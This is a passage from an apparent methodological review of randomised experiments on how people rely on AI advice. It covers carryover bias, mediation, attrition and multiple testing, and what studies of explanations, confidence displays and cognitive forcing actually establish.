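The opposite pattern, harm at first and benefit later, suggests that people need practice with the system before they use it on real cases. When a benefit fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or giving advice only where it is likely to help. They point out that a benefit could fade because people have begun to follow the AI blindly or because they have begun to ignore it, and they recommend interviews to find out which. Measuring how often people follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong would probably be more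 informative, since people often describe their own reliance poorly.

Few trials examine such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance from 2023 to mid-2026. In every trial, some people used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) dealt with how its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after its removal. The count is approximate because an AI tool found and screened the papers and extracted the data, and a single human reviewer then corrected its classification on this question for 36 trials.

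### Why randomising case by case is biased

In 52 of the 274 trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so the same person had AI on some cases and not on others. This design is attractive because each person serves as their own comparison. But if AI output appears on half the cases, everyone in the trial gets half the exposure they would get if AI were always present. A hospital wants to compare always having AI with never having it, and the trial includes neither situation.

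Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and people agree with its right and wrong answers equally often. Each extra percentage point of agreement then raises accuracy by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If constant exposure gradually adds 20 points to people's agreement, it raises their accuracy by 12 points. Exposure on half the cases raises it by 6, so the trial understates the global effect by 6 points.

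Wang and Baiocchi derived formulas for this error in long trials under three patterns of behaviour. In the formulas, p is the share of cases with AI output, μ is the AI's accuracy and β is the strength of carryover. The last column uses p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and |β| = 0.2.

| What repeated exposure does | Error in the estimated global effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People agree more with all output | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | −6 points |
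| People agree less after each error they see (β is negative) | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | +1.2 points |
| People learn to tell right output from wrong | −(1 − p)β | −10 points |

The trial therefore understates the benefit if people learn to use the AI well and overstates it if they grow tired of its mistakes. A longer trial makes the error larger. The three patterns are deliberately simple and assume that exposure to the AI doesn't change unaided decisions. If it does, the cases without AI also stop being a reliable comparison.

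Raji and Liu (2025) show in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that an experiment's design can change its result. They consider judges who see a computer's risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. A judge who sees scores for only some defendants may ignore them to treat all defendants consistently. One who sees many high-risk scores may run out of capacity to act on them, and one who sees a score turn out wrong may lose trust in the scores.

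Suppose the score would change a judge's decisions by 30 percentage points if she always followed it. She follows it 20% of the time at first, but seeing it on every case would raise that to 60%, so it would change her decisions by 18 points. A trial that showed her the score on half the cases would raise the rate by half as much, to 40%, and find an effect of only 12 points. If seeing more high-risk scores instead tired her and made her follow the score less often, the same trial would overstate the effect of showing it on every case.

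Raji and Liu simulated these behaviours with data from a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. Varying how often simulated judges saw the score changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulations assume that judges behave as the models describe, so they show only how large the error could be.

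Imai and colleagues, who ran the Wisconsin trial, had tested for carryover and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffles the order of cases but leaves the overall share of cases with a score unchanged. It can detect an effect of one case on the next, but not a change that depends on average exposure to scores.

The remedy is to randomise people instead of cases. Assigning each person to always have AI or never have it gives an unbiased estimate of the global effect, and 124 of the reviewed trials used this design. It can't separate the immediate effect from habituation, so Wang and Baiocchi propose a staggered design, which they call a stepped double wedge. Some people always have AI and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at different, randomly chosen times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. At any point, researchers can compare:

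- people who have just gained AI with people who have never had it, for the immediate effect
- people who have always had it with people who have just gained it, for habituation
- people who have just lost it with people who have never had it, for skilling.

The staggered design gives less precise estimates because each comparison uses only some of the participants. Wang and Baiocchi simulated the pattern in which people come to agree more with all AI output. When carryover was strong (β = 0.2), the staggered design estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with more than about 175 participants. When carryover was weak (β = 0.05), it needed about 3,700. The median trial in their review had 89. The design also assumes that participants don't influence one another, though colleagues in the same hospital may well do so. It further assumes that the AI stays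 the same and recommends a single answer, which excludes most chatbots.

Carryover can matter even in very short experiments. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians decided how to treat four patients described in writing. They had AI advice on three and decided on the other, chosen at random, without it. If the unaided patient was equally likely to appear at any point in the order, about three quarters of the unaided decisions came after the clinician had seen advice on another patient. Anything clinicians learned from that advice could have affected their unaided decisions.

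### Why an intervention worked

Suppose an experiment finds that an explanation increased reliance. Researchers often then claim that it did so by raising trust, which would make trust a *mediator* of the effect. The usual analysis multiplies the estimated effect of the explanation on trust by the estimated relationship between trust and reliance among people in the same experimental group. Only the first estimate is causal, because the experiment randomised who saw the explanation but not how much they trusted the AI. The second is a correlation, as it would be in a survey.

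An explanation could raise everyone's trust in the AI by one point without changing anyone's decisions. Suppose people who know little about the task both trust the AI more and follow it more, so that each extra point of trust goes with 10 percentage points more following, both among people who see the explanation and among those who don't. A mediation analysis would multiply 1 by 10, giving a false estimate that the explanation increased following by 10 points through trust. Because both groups follow the AI equally often, the analysis would also give a false estimate that the explanation reduced following by 10 points in some other way.

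Mediation analysis can give the right answer only if researchers have measured everything that influences both trust and reliance. Montgomery and colleagues warn that this is a strong assumption, even in an experiment. When they adjusted for how far participants felt from the judge politically, the estimated effect of Trump's endorsement shrank from −0.21 to −0.06. The adjusted figure has the same bias as the comparisons within subgroups, so the drop doesn't show that most of the effect worked through the judge's perceived politics.

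*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's style affects trust and, through trust, reliance. In the experiment, 407 people in Britain decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in a fictional city. They made a first decision, chatted with an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant's tone was either warm, with praise and emojis, or neutral. With each tone, it either did or did not relate its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The arguments were the same in all four conditions.

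In every condition, 54% to 60% of the participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. Neither warmth nor personalisation detectably changed this share. Participants who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to reject the budget, so trust predicted reliance. But neither style changed trust significantly, and their estimated effects on reliance through trust were close to zero.

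This correlation doesn't show that trust caused people to follow the assistant. Participants rated their trust after the final decision, which may have influenced the rating, and Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't establish trust as a mechanism. The experiment also can't rule out that trust matters, because the styles hardly changed it. Looking only at people who had first approved the budget causes no bias here, because they made that decision before they interacted with the assistant.

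Wolczynski and colleagues found that withholding some advice made people who considered themselves experts accept more of the remaining advice. They attribute this to a lower mental burden, but they did not assign that burden at random, so people who found the task tiring may have differed in other ways that also affected how much advice they accepted.

To test a mechanism properly, researchers would have to change it directly, but this is hard because almost anything that raises trust in an AI system also gives people information about it. Varying parts of the intervention is more practical. For example, one group could see a real explanation and another a text of the same length that praises the system but gives no reasons. If both texts raised trust equally but only the explanation changed decisions, trust would be unlikely to be the cause of that change.

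### Repeated decisions and small samples

If 44 physicians each diagnose six cases, the researchers have 264 decisions but far fewer independent pieces of evidence, because a careful physician tends to be careful on all six. When each person stays in one group, the effective number of observations is roughly

people × decisions per person ÷ [1 + (decisions per person − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With an r of 0.2, the 264 decisions are worth about 132. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 people, and the median number of decisions per person was 28. A trial of that size would have 2,492 decisions, but with an r of only 0.1 they would be worth about 670. An analysis that treated them all as independent would give a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be.

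Mixed-effects models, which the sepsis experiment used, can allow for differences between people. A small set of cases is harder to correct for. Suppose a warning helps physicians notice one obvious dosing error but not two subtle misdiagnoses. An experiment with a thousand physicians and only these three errors could measure the average effect very precisely, but it would provide evidence about only three errors. To draw conclusions about AI errors in general, researchers need many errors, ideally a random sample of those the system actually makes. Their analysis must also treat the cases as a sample.

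Small samples are a particular problem for claims about interactions (differences between effects), such as the claim that explanations help novices more than experts. In a two-by-two design, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting the main effect. Detecting one half as large, which is often more realistic, takes about 16 times as many.

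Yazan and colleagues report that warmth and personalisation each made the assistant less effective at lowering people's confidence in the experts, but that the two together did not. This interaction was 0.20 in standardised units, and they calculated that their experiment had an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.24 or more. If the true interaction is 0.20, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about a third of the time. Studies with this little power also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, so the result needs a larger replication. Their finding on reliance is uncertain too. The confidence interval for the effect of warmth runs from −0.22 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with no effect and with modest effects in either direction.

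Researchers who test whether an intervention's effect depends on a trait, such as how expert people think they are, must also decide when to measure that trait. Asking about it before the intervention may change how people respond, and asking afterwards may pick up the intervention's effect. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, show that researchers can learn little about such an interaction from either order without further assumptions. If the question comes first and could influence anyone's behaviour, the data are consistent with an interaction of any possible size.

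That is the worst case, and several political science experiments found that the timing made little difference. Blackwell and colleagues suggest randomising when people answer the question, then calculating how many of them the timing would have to influence to change the conclusion.

### Guessing the purpose and dropping out

Participants who guess what an experiment is about may do what they think the researchers want. A warning that the AI makes mistakes is also a strong hint that the task contains some. Random assignment does not prevent this, because only the group with the warning gets the hint. The effect may disappear at work, where nobody has planted errors.

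Researchers can make the purpose harder to guess by giving the control group a message of similar length and tone. They can also keep participants unaware of the other conditions, as the sepsis experiment did. Asking participants at the end what they thought the study was about is useful, but excluding those who guessed correctly is another form of selection after assignment. Because the warning makes the purpose easier to guess, excluding them would remove different kinds of people from the two groups.

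Dropout has the same effect without any decision by the researchers. Suppose an experiment assigns 100 people to a forced delay before they can accept AI output and 100 to no delay. Everyone in the control group finishes, and 65 answer a final test question correctly. In the delay group, 20 people quit out of annoyance, and 60 of the remaining 80 answer correctly. Among those who finish, the delay seems to raise accuracy from 65% to 75%. But accuracy across all 100 people assigned to the delay would be 60% if everyone who quit would have answered wrongly, and 80% if they would all have answered correctly. The effect of the delay could therefore be anything from −5 to +15 percentage points.

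Montgomery and colleagues recommend reporting such bounds, or contacting some of the people who left to get their answers. They also advise researchers to check participants' attention before random assignment. Yazan and colleagues excluded 21 of more than 400 people based on their behaviour after assignment. Twelve could not repeat a word that the assistant had given them during the chat, and another nine had finished unusually fast or slowly. With so few exclusions, the bias can't be large.

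### Many outcomes and bundled changes

Researchers can measure reliance in many ways, and each additional measure is another chance to find an effect that isn't there. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested three ways of presenting an AI writing assistant as having values, using three measures of reliance. That makes nine comparisons with the control group. If none of the presentations had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be 37%.

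The study corrected for multiple tests, but its conclusions still depend on which measure of reliance is used. One presentation reduced overall reliance, another reduced how often people modified suggestions, and none changed how often they accepted them. The reported p-value for overall reliance, below 0.001, also looks wrong. The test statistic of −2.54 implies about 0.006 in a one-sided test, which would narrowly miss the strictest threshold for nine tests (0.0056).

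Interventions also tend to change several things at once. In the flood-barrier experiment, personalised answers were about 21 words longer, and both warmth and personalisation made the text easier to read. Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length and readability to check whether these explained their results. The separate effects of warmth and personalisation on confidence in the experts were then no longer significant, but the interaction between them remained. They note that the adjustment cannot separate style from length, because the style had changed the length. A better experiment would make all the answers the same length.

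A bundle of changes can still be worth testing. Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately combined two changes by telling participants that the AI would advise selectively and then letting them experience it. A bank introducing such a system would do both, so it needs to know the combined effect. To test whether the announcement alone is enough, researchers would need a group that heard it but still received advice on every decision.

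Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before seeing the data, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever outcome or subgroup gives the best result. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people judging the answers to questions, found no significant difference between the intervention and control groups on any of three outcomes in its preregistered analyses. When the researchers later looked at the two waves of participants separately, the intervention group did significantly worse on all three in the first wave. Readers can see from the plan that this was not the original test, so they can treat the result as a lead for further research.

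A preregistered analysis can still be the wrong one. If researchers preregister a comparison of switch rates after initial disagreements, the course that taught people the easy cases will still appear to reduce reliance by 20 percentage points.

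## Explanations and confidence displays: what the experiments establish

Designers add reasons or confidence levels to AI output hoping that people will notice when it is wrong. A radiologist who reads that an AI system rated a mammogram suspicious because of a shadow can look at the shadow and recognise a harmless fold of skin. If explanations usually work like this, they should improve people's discrimination between right and wrong output, so that people follow less wrong output and about as much right output as before.

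Better decisions overall would not confirm this. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right:

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66 |
| Explanation that persuades | 85% | 65% | 75 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 70% | 20% | 72 |

The persuasive explanation produces the most correct decisions because the AI is usually right, even though people accept more of the AI's errors than they do with no explanation. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to analyze the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong.

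### Persuasion and checking

Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiments used law-school questions and two sets of reviews that people had to judge as positive or negative. The explanations did not improve performance, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that explanations can also make people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people who saw the explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the answer. When the maze was easy, the explanation made little difference, because people could solve it themselves just as easily.

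The two results are consistent if, as Vasconcelos and colleagues argue, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Tracing a highlighted route through a maze takes much less effort than finding one, and a route that runs through a wall is plainly wrong. But checking an argument about a law-school question takes most of the work of answering it, and people who don't do that work can only judge whether the argument sounds good.

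### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

Language models can write a good-sounding argument for almost any answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested what such arguments do to medical decisions. They recruited 257 medical students in China, who each worked through 15 patient cases with five possible drugs. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and then revised their division. Random assignment decided whether the advice came with reasons. The outcome was the percentage that a student finally gave to the right drug:

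| | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| GPT-4o wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Because GPT-4o was right on 73% of the cases, the explanations raised the average score by 3.3 points. If it had been right on fewer than about 44%, the same two effects would have lowered the average. *AI Transparency Paradox*, another draft of the study, gives the two effects as 4.3 and −4.6 points. Those imply an average gain of about 1.9 points, but the draft reports 3.2, so the figures in the table are more credible.

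Khanna and colleagues describe the effect of an explanation as a multiplier on the odds a student gives to the recommended drug:

odds after advice = odds before advice × 4μ ÷ (1 − μ) × m

Here μ is the AI's accuracy and m is the multiplier. The 4 appears because a wrong recommendation could be any of four drugs. A student with no idea which drug is right gives the recommended one a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. With μ at 0.73 and no explanation (m = 1), the advice should raise this to 73%. If an explanation doubles the odds, the student ends up at 84%. Explanations help people reject errors only if m is larger for right answers than for wrong ones. If explanations are equally convincing in both cases, as Khanna and colleagues assume for language models, a rational reader would ignore how convincing they sound and keep m at 1.

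The reasons had the largest effect when a student's first answer differed from GPT-4o's. Students whose first answer was wrong gave the right drug 74.6% of their points after correct advice without reasons, and 88.4% after correct advice with reasons. For students whose first answer was right and who then received wrong advice, the share was 35.7% without reasons and 21.3% with them. Reasons raised the share after correct advice by almost as much as they lowered it after wrong advice, which suggests that they made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. Wrong advice did most of its harm even without reasons, since students who had started with the right drug then gave it only about a third of their points.

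One of the study's stronger claims, that students treated explained advice as if GPT-4o were 88% accurate, 15 points above the truth, needs qualifying. Students who saw no explanations treated correct advice as if the AI were 84% accurate, so the explanations added only about 4 points. The instructions said only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, so assuming 84% was not unreasonable.

The other claim is that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad. The evidence is that explanations increased the shift towards the recommended drug by 7.7 points when it was wrong, but by only 2.3 points when it was right. However, students who received correct advice without reasons already gave the recommended drug 87%, which left little room for a further shift.

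The estimate of harm may also depend on very few errors. The decision counts work out to exactly 11 right and four wrong recommendations per student. Independent random draws would have given some students more errors than others, so everyone probably saw the same 15 cases. If so, the loss of 4.9 points comes from only four of GPT-4o's mistakes, and a different four mistakes might have produced a different figure.

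Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a similar pattern with many more images. They asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images from a pool of 82, and the AI was right on ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays, and to answer either before or after seeing it.

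Only people who answered before seeing the AI's output gave unaided judgments, so the comparison with and without AI uses only their answers. The table shows how many percentage points each display added to their accuracy.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
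| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column, so the more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. In the statistical model, written explanations caused significantly more harm than the plain answer when the AI was wrong, by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). But the displays did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), a news report on the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, gives the same figures for people without medical training.

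The fall of 21 points when the AI was wrong was larger than the rise of 13 when it was right, but people also disagreed with the AI more often at first on those images, so more of their answers could change. If their unaided accuracy was 70% on both kinds of image, which is close to the average, they would have disagreed at first with 30% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With written explanations, they would then have switched to the AI's answer in about 45% of the cases where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong, compared with 29% and 21% with the plain answer. On this assumption, people were somewhat selective with either display, and possibly a little more so with the written explanation. They still accepted more errors with the written explanation, although explanations are meant to help people reject them.

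The design made errors hard to detect from the written explanations. An image model made the predictions, and a separate AI model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for them. When the image model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's irregular shape and colour as signs of melanoma. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made the explanations sound confident. An explanation that listed the missing signs of melanoma might have had a different effect.

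### Are doctors harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in each of 12 images. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. Unaided, the physicians put the right disease first on 11.5% of images, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI output hardly changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT's news office, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and so catches a bad explanation.

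The experiment offers little support for this. If physicians are right on only 11.5% of images without help, copying every wrong suggestion could lower their accuracy by at most about 11.5 points. Most of them had a diagnosis in mind, but it was usually wrong, and replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered their accuracy. A better measure would be how often physicians named the same wrong disease as the AI, with and without seeing its output.

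Khanna and colleagues' results show how much starting scores matter when comparing groups. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered the score of the least accurate quarter of students from 9.2% to 6.6%, and that of the most accurate quarter from 25.5% to 15.5%. The most accurate students lost about four times as many percentage points because they started with higher scores, so comparing points lost would make the least accurate students seem the most resilient.

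The same weakness affects another of Xu and colleagues' measures. They call participants "deferential" if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. By this measure, medical students doing the same task deferred more often than physicians, by 6.7 percentage points (0.4 to 13.0). But a physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each of these images right would get two out of two wrong 78% of the time, and so count as deferential. Less skilled people are more likely to get these images wrong whether or not they follow the AI. This also weakens the finding that deferential people had lower unaided accuracy, since the definition partly guarantees it.

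It is also uncertain whether explanations help physicians less than a plain answer. Written explanations raised physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points and the plain answer raised it by 25.8, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from explanations being 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. Physicians with written explanations had a better sense of when they were right than physicians without AI. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. However, physicians without AI were nearly always wrong, so their accuracy varied little, which limits how strongly it could correlate with confidence.

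Answering before seeing the AI's output did not detectably change people's final accuracy, although Xu and colleagues recommend it. The difference was half a percentage point among people without medical training and two points among physicians, and both confidence intervals included zero. Seeing the AI's output first seemed to make more people defer to it, but this effect was not statistically significant among people without medical training.

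### What a reason adds to a recommendation

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report an experiment that tested explanations on real applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. They made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject a proposal, in one of three conditions: with no AI recommendation, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

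*The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier paper on the experiment, reports that the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 students. Each worked in two of the three conditions, and the conditions, their order and the proposals were randomly assigned. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 proposals and rejecting 28.

The main result is that evaluators with AI were "19% more likely" to agree with its recommendation. The baseline is the condition without recommendations, and the figure means percentage points, as the abstract of a working paper that the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care reposted makes clear. The earlier paper breaks the agreement down:

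| | No recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 recommended rejection | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |

Nearly all of the 19 points therefore come from the recommendation itself, and the rationale added only about 2. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, such as poor overall quality, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they also saw a rationale. The rationale made no detectable difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejected it on factual grounds, such as the lack of a prototype. This fits the idea that people accept what they can't easily check, although proposals rejected on subjective grounds may also have differed in other ways.

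Lane and colleagues judged the quality of the decisions by comparing them with in-depth evaluations by experts. Evaluators in both AI conditions did better than those without recommendations. The rationale increased agreement but did not improve decisions further. It may also have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential, but Lane and colleagues present this evidence as tentative. Expert opinion is a reasonable standard for a first screening, though it cannot show which proposals would have succeeded.

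Random assignment supports the comparisons between the three conditions, but not the claim that persuasive wording and consistency across criteria "drove" agreement, because nobody randomised the wording. GPT-4 wrote a rationale for each proposal, so the wording varied with the proposal. If a proposal has an obvious flaw, it is easy to write a convincing case for rejection, and evaluators would probably reject the proposal regardless of the rationale. To test the wording itself, researchers would need to randomly assign evaluators different rationales for the same recommendation.

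The same problem affects the finding that evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it rejected a proposal on factual grounds. Paying closer attention may have helped them notice errors, but evaluators who already disagreed with GPT-4 may also have clicked more to look for evidence. Even the condition without recommendations included some AI, because evaluators in all three conditions could open an AI-written summary of the proposal.

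### Confidence as a number

A confidence display can improve discrimination even if people don't examine the AI's reasoning. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of cases, whatever the AI's confidence. The AI shows high confidence on half of the cases and is right on 90% of them. It shows low confidence on the other half and is right on 60%. If the doctor follows the AI only when its confidence is high, the doctor is right on 80% of all cases, compared with 70% for the doctor alone and 75% for the AI alone. But if the AI is right on 75% of cases at either confidence level, the display doesn't help the doctor decide when to follow it.

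In the study by Khanna and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence was almost useless in this sense. GPT-4o was right on 74.4% of the cases where it was highly confident, which implies about 72% for the rest. The students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help. The average student was therefore more likely to be right by following GPT-4o than by ignoring it, even when it was less confident.

Half of the students in the experiment saw GPT-4o's confidence, in the form "70% medication B, 30% medication A". The others saw only its first choice. These are the average percentages they gave to the right drug:

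| | First choice only | Two choices with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o right, no explanation | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o wrong, no explanation | 10.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o right, explanation | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o wrong, explanation | 7.3% | 11.6% |

Students shown probabilities did worse when GPT-4o was right and better when it was wrong. Among students without explanations, the two effects nearly cancelled out, with average scores of 67.7% with probabilities and 68.1% without. Among those with explanations, the averages were 70.4% with probabilities and 72.1% without. Students shown probabilities seem to have been more cautious but no more accurate overall.

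Students gained more when the advice was wrong than they lost when it was right. They may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may have done better only because the probabilities came with a second drug to consider, which was sometimes the right one. The scoring also exaggerates students' caution. A student who copies GPT-4o's probabilities of 70% and 30% gets a score of only 70% when its first choice is right, but would prescribe the same drug as a student who gave that choice 100%.

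Khanna and colleagues conclude, more surprisingly, that showing probabilities makes misleading explanations more harmful. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if they saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they did not. The 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance. Students who saw both probabilities and explanations also did better on wrong advice than students who saw explanations alone. Their drop was larger only because students who saw just probabilities scored higher than students who saw neither.

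A more informative signal may work better. The traffic lights in Qazi and colleagues' trial came from other language models, which may disagree with ChatGPT when it is wrong. However, the trial did not test the lights on their own.

### Doubt in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, which are vaguer than numbers but fit into a conversation. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with its answers less often and were right more often. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

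These results are more encouraging than those for probabilities, but they don't establish that people became more selective. If a system is wrong often enough, people who follow it less will make fewer mistakes, even if they are no better at spotting its errors. Such phrases could help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones if they appeared mainly beside wrong answers, which requires the model's uncertainty estimates to predict its errors.

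Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. People read a language model's answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the accuracy of answers with standard explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this improvement in people's estimates, not in decisions with consequences.

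In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, explanations of the AI system's uncertainty hardly changed how often workers used its verdicts. The explanations could still have changed which verdicts they used. The explanations may also have mattered less in this task because workers could check the documents themselves.

### When explanations do help

The best-supported finding is that a fluent written explanation makes people follow AI output more, including when the output is wrong. This can still improve decisions if the AI is more accurate than the person. There is much less evidence that explanations help people reject errors, and it comes mainly from tasks where an error is easy to see once the explanation points to it.

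The format of an explanation also matters. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each did no better than those who saw a plain diagnosis. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw five diagnoses gave the same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw a plain diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning did so in about 30% of cases or fewer.

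Length can't explain this contrast, since the list averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility. But GPT-4's errors also differed between formats, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a small benefit for specialists. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists, averaged over cancerous and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with plain AI output and 82.7% when it came with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same dermatologists worked under both conditions, so practice may have contributed to the gain. The average gain also can't show whether they rejected more of the AI's errors or followed more of its correct advice.

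Explanations can also help people combine an AI's prediction with information the AI doesn't have. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers, using an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to overrule it. They objected to how the AI reached its recommendation, although following it was still more profitable.

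In a second experiment, explanations complemented information that only the participants had, and this made their decisions more accurate. A radiologist who knows that her patient has had breast surgery could benefit in the same way. If the explanation shows that the AI rated the image as suspicious because of the scar, she has a good reason to reject the rating. Without the explanation, she can't tell whether the AI has mistaken the scar for a tumour or found something she missed. Participants in the experiment still undervalued the explanations, so people may not ask for them even where they help.

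## Forced reflection, warnings, training and incentives

Explanations and confidence displays add information to AI output. Other interventions leave the output as it is and try to change how people treat it, by making them think first, warning them, training them or paying them to be right. Any of these could reduce acceptance of incorrect output by making people generally more cautious, so it matters whether they also rejected more correct output.

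### Cognitive forcing

Under cognitive forcing, a radiologist might have to rate a mammogram herself before the AI system's rating appears, click a button to see the rating, or wait while the system seems to be working. The idea is that people think less hard once they see an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three designs with 199 online workers in the United States. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Some workers saw the suggestion at once, some only after answering, clicking or waiting 30 seconds, and some had no AI. The table shows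 how often they picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | All questions | AI right (estimated) | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 72% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 67% | 27% |

Buçinca and colleagues report the first and last columns, and the middle one can be calculated from them because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Cognitive forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that workers followed from 64% to 48%. Wrong suggestions had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points. But accuracy across all questions hardly changed, which implies that workers did about 5 points worse when the AI was right. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but greater caution would also produce a drop like this.

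The experiment also leaves open why forcing worked. Everyone who waited 30 seconds then saw AI output, so the wait might have worked by giving people time to look at the meal properly. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because they often picked ingredients that were not on the plate. The results may not apply to such careless participants, who are probably the most likely to copy a suggestion.

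Another way to make people think is to give them the reasoning but not the answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried this with 400 online workers, who answered two difficult law-school reasoning questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Each time, they answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. The analysis covers only cases where the first answer differed from the advice. This causes little bias because the intervention came after the first answer.

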